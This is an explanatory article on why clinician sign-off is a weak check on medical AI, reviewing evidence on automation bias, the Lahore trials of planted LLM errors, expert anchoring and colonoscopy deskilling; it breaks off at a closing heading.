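# Designing human-AI workflows in medicine that do more than ask a clinician to sign off on the AI's answer

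## Why a clinician's final sign-off is a weak check

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in medicine mark suspicious spots on scans, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis and draft diagnoses from written notes. The usual safeguard is final sign-off, in which the AI produces an answer first and a clinician then approves, edits or rejects it. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this arrangement, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an analysis in The BMJ.

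Suppose a man with a cough has a chest X-ray. Software analyses the image and either draws a box around a patch in the right lung or reports that it found nothing. The radiologist opens the image with the software's result already displayed, agrees or disagrees, and signs the report. The man's doctor then acts on it. The sequence is much the same when a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, drafts a likely diagnosis from the notes of a visit. The physician reads the draft and signs it.

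The software can miss a disease (a false negative) or flag a patient who doesn't have it (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity misses 10 of every 100 people with the disease and raises a false alarm for 20 of every 100 without it. The radiologist is there to catch both kinds of error. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician in this role the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

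### Four ways the review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment that produced both. Correct alerts from prescribing software cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about a faulty prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without the software. Physicians also follow wrong advice from language models, at least in vignette studies, where they decide written cases rather than those of their own patients.

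A reviewer who distrusts the software can still miss its errors because of lost attention, known as vigilance failure. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* recounts that researchers first measured it in Second World War radar operators, whose ability to spot targets declined within a 30-minute session. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the fourteen radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers that the radiologists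 had missed in the clinic.

Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, since everyone in the later session knew it was a study. The rare thing was also a cancer, not a software error, so applying the result to AI review is an inference. It seems a fair one, and it suggests that as the AI improves and its errors become rarer, a reviewer is likely to miss a larger share of them.

Deskilling, the gradual loss of a clinician's unaided ability after working with AI, removes the knowledge that the review depends on. A radiologist who has read scans with AI for years may check them as carefully as ever but no longer recognize what is wrong. There is little direct evidence of this effect. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found such evidence in only one study, of colonoscopy in Poland.

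Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't require any special trust in machines. A physician who reads "pneumonia" at the top of a draft may never consider a less common condition that also fits. A language model can anchor too, if the physician types in a working diagnosis before asking for its opinion. The problem is probably worst for written diagnoses. A radiologist can check a box on a mammogram by looking inside it, but checking a fluent paragraph of diagnosis, as Sánchez points out, takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this may be why language models have helped physicians less than image software has, but nobody has tested the hypothesis directly.

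Clinical working conditions also push clinicians towards approving the AI's answer. In an example from Toro-Tobon, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Following the AI may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and, if the AI turns out to be right, facing liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis. According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, review can protect people only if the reviewer knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. In *Who's really in the loop*, Abulibdeh (2026) doubts that clinicians usually meet these conditions and calls the arrangement more symbolic reassurance than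 protection.

### The arithmetic of a reviewed answer

For a yes-or-no decision, the error rate of the AI and clinician together is

P(team wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(clinician accepts, given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(clinician wrongly overrides, given AI right)

The left-hand product counts the AI's errors that get through. The right-hand product counts correct answers that the clinician spoils. (With more than two possible answers there is a further leak, since a clinician can reject a wrong diagnosis and put another wrong one in its place.)

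In this invented example, an AI answers 1,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. The clinician accepts 40% of its wrong answers and overrides 2% of its right ones. The clinician therefore misses 40 of the AI's 100 errors and introduces 18 new ones by overriding some of its 900 correct answers. Together they make 58 errors, where the AI alone would have made 100, so the review is well worth having.

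Suppose a new version of the AI makes half as many errors, 50 in 1,000. The clinician, who now seldom sees an error, accepts 70% of them and still overrides 2% of the right answers. That leaves 35 accepted errors and 19 right answers changed to wrong ones, 54 errors in all. Halving the AI's error rate has reduced the team's errors by only four in a thousand cases. The review now adds more errors than it removes, because the clinician corrects 15 wrong answers but spoils 19 right ones. To break even, the clinician would have to override no more than 15 of the 950 right answers, about 1.6%. Patients could still be better off, since catching 15 cancers would matter far more than avoiding 19 needless recalls. A designer should therefore do the calculation separately for people with and without the disease.

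*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides real counts for every term. In this experiment, four radiologists reviewed 220 women's mammograms, on which a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had already marked suspicious areas. Counting each breast separately, there were 1,760 reviews.

| First reader's result | Number | Reviewer left it | Reviewer changed it |
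|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| False alarm | 394 | 201 | 193 |
| Cancer found | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Healthy breast cleared | 998 | 943 | 55 |

The reviewers accepted 233 of the first readers' 446 errors, or 52%, and overrode 68 of their 1,314 correct answers, or 5%. Review therefore lowered the error rate from 25% to about 17% (301 of 1,760). The reviewers were worse at catching missed cancers than false alarms. These rates don't apply to ordinary screening, because the researchers chose a set of women in which cancer was common.

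The reviewers weren't especially deferential to the AI, either. After accounting for whether the first read was correct, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. This extra scrutiny didn't make up for the AI's additional false alarms. Its specificity was only 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists, so final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%).

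Wrong overrides matter more as the AI improves. In a vignette trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. Physicians who had access to the model gained little from it. The trial didn't measure why, but they may have dismissed good suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

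### Two readers and their shared errors

How much a second reader helps depends on how often the two readers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 cancers. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the cancers. If they always miss the same 20, the second reader adds nothing. More generally, if both readers have a miss rate e and their misses have a correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a cancer is e² + ρe(1 − e). With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12 of 100 cancers, three times as many as if their errors were independent.

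(This counts a cancer as found if either reader flags it. The same rule piles up false alarms: two independent readers who each wrongly flag 10% of healthy women will between them flag 19%. That is why screening programmes with two readers commonly add arbitration, a further human decision when the two disagree.)

A clinician who signs off on an AI's answer sees it before forming a view, so the clinician's judgment isn't independent. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other (2026)* ties the standard independence assumption to an idealised setting in which neither the human nor the algorithm has access to the other's output. Hiding the outputs is necessary but not sufficient, because two readers who never communicate will still share some misses, such as tumours too faint for either to see easily. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals (2026)* proves that a team that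 weighs the two answers by confidence can beat its better member only if the correlation between their errors stays below a threshold, which falls as the members get more accurate.

People also tend to give agreement too much weight. A radiologist who agrees with the AI after seeing its box may feel that two observers have confirmed the finding, but this is weaker evidence than two independent readings. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* models this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent loses accuracy whenever there is any overlap, and the loss grows as the overlap does.

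AI can also lead people to make the same errors even when they aren't using it. In *Tool and Trainer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Novices who trained with AI help became more accurate individually, but they shared more errors than novices who had the help only while doing the task, so pooling their judgments helped less. In a follow-up experiment, however, AI help during early casework reduced shared errors once the novices worked unaided. The timing of the help seems to matter, at least for beginners.

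Pairing a person with an AI can still help because they often make different kinds of errors, but a final sign-off loses part of that benefit. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) note in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that image noise a person would ignore can mislead an AI, while the same AI may detect signs of cancer too small for a person to see.

### What a designer can change

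Final sign-off is one setting of several choices that a hospital or a software maker could make differently.

| Choice | Under final sign-off | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | The AI | The clinician, who records an independent read before seeing anyone else's; or both at once, each blind to the other |
| What the AI shows | Its answer | A marked region, a probability, or a notice that it is withholding an answer likely to mislead (selective prediction) |
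| When it shows it | Before the clinician decides | After the clinician has committed to an answer or waited (cognitive forcing), or only if the clinician's decision looks unsafe (safety net) |
| To whom | The clinician in charge of the case | A second reader, or an arbitrator |
| How many people look | One | Two for risky cases, one or none for safe ones |
| Who decides | The clinician who saw the AI's answer | An arbitrator when readers disagree, or the AI alone for some cases |

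Hospitals already vary how AI fits into the clinician's workflow, though mostly to save time. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in real clinical use, from a search that ended in May 2023. Thirty-seven described the workflow. In 16 of these, the AI did triage, moving urgent scans up the list or sending an alert. In 13, it was a second reader, and the clinician could see its marks while working in eight studies and only afterwards in five. In five, all on outlining organs or other structures, the AI went first and the clinician corrected its work. In two, the AI was a gatekeeper that passed on only suspicious cases, and in one, the radiologist chose how to use it.

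Of the 33 studies that measured time, 22 reported faster work, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. When Wenderott and colleagues pooled the comparable studies, they found no significant time saving in reading CT scans, in colonoscopy, or in the turnaround of scans flagged for bleeding in the brain. The pooled studies varied greatly, and more than half of all 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest. The most consistent savings came from outlining organs, the one task where the AI worked first. Three studies of outlining reported time cuts of 30% to about 50%, in one case from 27 minutes to 15. Outlines are also unusually easy to check, because the clinician can see at a glance where the line leaves the edge of the organ.

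## When physicians are given wrong AI advice: the Lahore trial

Teaching clinicians that AI makes mistakes is not enough to prevent automation bias. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with physicians who had already had that teaching, and found that wrong AI advice still lowered their scores. They reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in the journal NEJM AI.

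The trial ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025, with 44 physicians from several Pakistani medical institutions. Each had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to the trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

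Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in both groups looked at it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), gives the scoring plan. For each case, a participant names three possible diagnoses, lists the findings for and against each, picks the most likely diagnosis and proposes up to three next steps. Plausible diagnoses earn one point each, and the other parts earn one point if partly right and two if fully right. The main result is the percentage of points earned, so it measures the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer.

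| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The model-adjusted differences are somewhat larger than the unadjusted ones (11.6 and 14.4 points). The size of the effect is uncertain because the trial had so few physicians, but even the low end of the interval is a fall of about eight points.

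These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the second group received correct advice on half of its cases. If that group did as well as the first on those three cases, it scored about 62% on the three with wrong advice, some 23 points below the first group. The 62% also includes physicians who never looked at the advice.

### Is training a remedy?

The trial is evidence against the hope that 20 hours of training makes AI advice safe to offer. It doesn't show that training is useless, because everyone in it was trained, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

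An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, shows why trained physicians might defer. The researchers trained 60 physicians, then gave all of them conventional resources and some of them GPT-4o as well. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, in about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. According to LUMS, the training had covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes, and physicians beat the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Still, a physician who knows that the model usually outscores physicians has a decent reason to accept a plausible answer from it.

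(It is tempting to compare the 73.3% in the later trial with the 42.6% here and conclude that even half-faulty advice beats none. But physicians with half-faulty advice also outscored the earlier trial's physicians with ordinary advice, so the later cases were probably easier or the grading more generous. The later trial had no group without AI, which leaves the question open.)

A simple warning may do little to prevent errors while the wrong advice is on the screen. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants who weren't clinicians classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on one type of sample. People warned about the risk of AI error misclassified 32% of those samples, compared with 35% for people who weren't warned and 4% for people without the AI. The warning made more difference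 in the second phase, when the error rates were 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% for people without the AI.

### Trust in machines, or ordinary misinformation?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) question how much the Lahore result has to do with automation, arguing that it resembles the known effect of any inaccurate information on diagnosis. On this view, a misleading referral letter or a colleague's mistaken hunch could have done similar damage.

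The best remedy depends on why physicians defer to wrong advice. If they defer because it comes from a machine, teaching them to be warier of machines should help. If they would defer to any plausible wrong answer, it makes more sense to change when they see the advice or to tell them how reliable it is.

The Lahore trial can't settle this, because nobody in it received human advice. A better test would give physicians identical advice, some of it right and some wrong, and tell half of them that it came from an AI and half that it came from a colleague. The quantity to look at is

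(accuracy with right "AI" advice − accuracy with wrong "AI" advice) − (accuracy with right "human" advice − accuracy with wrong "human" advice)

This should be well above zero if physicians place too much trust in machines specifically, and close to zero if they are just vulnerable to bad information from any source. Adding a group that receives no advice would show how much of each gap comes from good advice helping and how much from bad advice doing harm.

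Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run most of this experiment. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians in the United States and Canada, and showed each one eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told half the physicians that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

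Inaccurate advice made both the radiologists and the other physicians much less accurate, and labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but followed it just as much. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for the objection. The experiment was too small to exclude a modest effect of the label, especially among the internal and emergency physicians. It also predates the wide use of language models, and physicians may feel differently about AI now. Changing the label also tests only the effect of believing that a machine gave the advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software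 can influence them before they have looked properly. And a physician who is no more likely to accept wrong advice from a machine than from a colleague will still accept more of it from the machine if it comes with every case.

Clinicians can also trust AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right kept their answer 85.6% of the time when the AI gave wrong advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. Telling these dermatologists to be more sceptical would probably have made their decisions worse. But in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less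 trust in them.

### Matching scrutiny to performance

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose that clinicians check the AI's answers closely where it is often wrong and lightly where it has proved reliable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI gets 30% of rare skin conditions wrong but only 2% of common ones, and a careful check catches 60% of its errors. Checking 100 rare cases would catch 18 errors, while the same work on 100 common cases would catch about one, so a physician with limited time should focus on the rare ones.

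The proposal also changes how one might judge the Lahore physicians. They were using a model that had outscored their peers, and they didn't know that the researchers had made half of its recommendations wrong, so light scrutiny may have been reasonable. To do better, they would have needed to know which recommendations were doubtful, and they couldn't learn that from the model's average accuracy.

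The Lahore team tried supplying this information in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

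That is encouraging, although the interval is wide and the trial tested both cues together, so the benefit could have come from either. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to notice. If a model makes a mistake without anyone's help, other models may well share it, and then the light would be green for a wrong answer. (A stricter version of the idea hides the doubtful advice altogether.)

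### Overturning a correct first judgment

The Lahore trial didn't record what each physician would have answered without the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recorded unaided estimates from 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with predictions from an AI. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half of the images and quite wrong on many of the others. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

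The percentage matters because direct DNA sequencing of a tumour needs a sample with at least about 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that falls short, the test may miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. The AI corrected a wrong first answer in only 29.

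By that measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet it also brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the timer, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The two results are compatible because the experts didn't simply adopt the AI's number. They roughly split the difference:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

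Averaging two imperfect estimates usually reduces the error, but it can also move an estimate across a threshold. If an expert's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, the final estimate is about 29% (leaving out the model's constant term). The expert has moved only partway towards the AI's estimate, but a sample that was unfit for sequencing now looks fit.

These reversals were equally common with and without the timer (19 each), but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the timer and 19.4 without. The experts also gave the AI's number more weight when they were short of time (0.48 instead of 0.41). However, a ten-second countdown is artificial, and time pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of samples waiting.

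More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance was 0.51, and it fell by about 0.06 with each step up the four experience bands. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so this is weak evidence about beginners. Rosbach and colleagues note that people who rely less on the AI also make less use of it when it is right.

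The 7% figure is a share of all the AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the risk must be higher when an expert who is initially right gets wrong advice from the AI. However, no group did the second round without the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

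### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians might still learn to distrust a faulty system by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), using two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians (105 in one and 118 in the other). Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

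| | Drug works | Drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness, as judged for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's effectiveness, as judged for "less sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
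| Correct judgment for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians treated far more of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better for those patients. In the experiment where the drug worked, they therefore withheld a useful treatment from many patients because of a meaningless label. Neither these participants' views of the AI's reliability nor their views of AI in general predicted how often they gave the drug.

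Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer. The physicians knew nothing about the disease except what the experiment told them, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In the experiment with the working drug, they also left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn what would have happened without the drug.

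That defence is weaker for the useless drug. The average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, who recovered at the same rate, and still rated the drug as moderately effective. The AI's labels don't explain all of this mistake. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients would recover anyway, and the physicians thought the drug worked even for patients labelled less sensitive. The labels account more directly for the 20-point gap in the drug's rated effectiveness between the two labelled groups.

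These experiments had no comparison with labels from a human expert. However, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of anonymous internet users, in which the classification was not presented as an AI's. The participants were different, so the studies aren't directly comparable, but the earlier result fits the objection that people hold on to wrong information whether or not it came from a machine.

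## Colonoscopy: what happens to skill when the AI is switched off

The Lahore physicians and the pathology experts made their mistakes with the AI's advice in front of them. Clinicians who use AI every day may also get worse at working without it, and the most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and withdraws it slowly, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp.

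Hospitals measure how well endoscopists find adenomas by their adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one, because nobody can count the adenomas they miss. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients, since adenomas are more common in men and older people, and finding a second adenoma in the same patient doesn't raise it.

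### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using detection software in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from AI-off days with those from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give people time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

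| Centre | ADR before AI | ADR after AI arrived, on AI-off days | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). From a starting rate of 28.4%, that implies a rate of about 21.5%, a slightly larger fall than the unadjusted one.

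The fall was very uneven. It was steepest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean (an unusually good few months tend to be followed by ordinary ones). The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, so the overall figure depends heavily on them.

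### Busier centres and different patients

The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Endoscopists who hurry tend to find less, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each endoscopist took to withdraw the camera, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

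The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The adjustment covered both age and sex, but it grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over, and more than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the examination. Sánchez also suggests seasonal variation as a possible explanation, since each period lasted only three months.

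The results from AI-on days fit these explanations at least as well as they fit deskilling. With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, though this difference could be chance. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists had less time, the rate would fall with or without the AI. Deskilling could produce the same pattern only if the endoscopists had started searching so much less carefully that the AI couldn't make up for it.

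Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers, that randomised trials of detection software may overstate its benefit. The trials show an average gain of 8.1 percentage points in the ADR, but the endoscopists who perform the unaided colonoscopies may use AI with other patients. If using AI weakens their unaided work, the measured gain is too large. In the Polish centres, AI seems to add 2.9 points compared with AI-off days in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 points compared with the months before.

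*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published criticism, raises another objection, that the endoscopists didn't find significantly fewer adenomas per colonoscopy or fewer advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer. This objection is fairly weak. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate (ADR), and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas stayed at 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of about half.

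Budzyń and two co-authors replied to letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They conceded that their work was hypothesis-generating and said the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### After the AI is gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured performance by the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, instead of by the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

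| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of them did worse and three did better.

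This doesn't quite contradict the Polish result. The 5 mm threshold excludes the smallest polyps, which make up much of what detection software adds. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues (who include Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study) stress that the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. The fall in the Polish study may therefore be an effect that wears off once endoscopists stop using AI altogether.

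Inattention seems a more plausible explanation than forgetting. People with decades of practice probably wouldn't lose the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months, but they could easily get used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. The patient's adenoma is missed either way, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy, because more practice won't necessarily cure inattention.

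Taishi Okumura and colleagues studied a setting closer to the Polish one in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). A Japanese centre installed detection software in half of its endoscopy units, and its endoscopists worked both with and without it for three years. Their adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI didn't decline, and those who had started with an ADR of at least 25% kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill. The patients may not have been comparable either, since the endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the unaided group and 16 in the AI group. Okumura, in *Reply to Henry and East*, attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, and says that studies of deskilling have varied too much for firm conclusions.

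There is little evidence that colonoscopy software causes a lasting loss of skill. A temporary drop in skill on days when the AI is off is a more credible worry, but the main evidence for it is the Polish study, and the Japanese study is evidence against it.

### Trainees who never had the skill

According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), deskilling shows up as lower scores on tests that a clinician used to do well on, and restoring practice should in principle reverse it. A trainee who works with AI from the start may instead never acquire the skill, which medical educators call never-skilling. This is harder to notice because the trainee has no better past record for comparison. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat summarises a 2026 Nature Medicine paper on this risk and cautions that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking.

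The little evidence from colonoscopy points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software with three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all without AI, the software-trained group had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the other group. The software-trained group also found sessile lesions (flat growths that are easy to overlook) in more patients, 12.5% against 7.1%. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught this group to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

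The comparison covers only six endoscopists, though, and they were not randomly assigned to a training method. The 6,000 patients make the rates precise, but the three who trained with AI may simply have been better endoscopists. The less experienced Norwegians didn't get worse either, but there was no similar group without AI to show how much they should have improved in the meantime. Three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

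AI has also helped learners in other medical tasks. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, people learned to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI displayed the path an expert's instruments would take. They continued to outperform the comparison group in three test sessions without the guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 radiology residents learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

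The results outside medicine are less encouraging. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the task, compared with 67% for those without one. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for fraction problems solved fewer and skipped more once they lost access to it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI also did worse on their own later, but that an AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided the harm.

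The kind of help the AI gives may explain the difference. A box on the screen shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still has to examine the polyp and decide what it is, usually with a supervisor in the room. A finished answer leaves the trainee much less to do. If so, a language model that gives a diagnosis is a greater risk to trainees' skills than polyp detection is, but nobody has compared the two directly.

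### Practising and testing without AI

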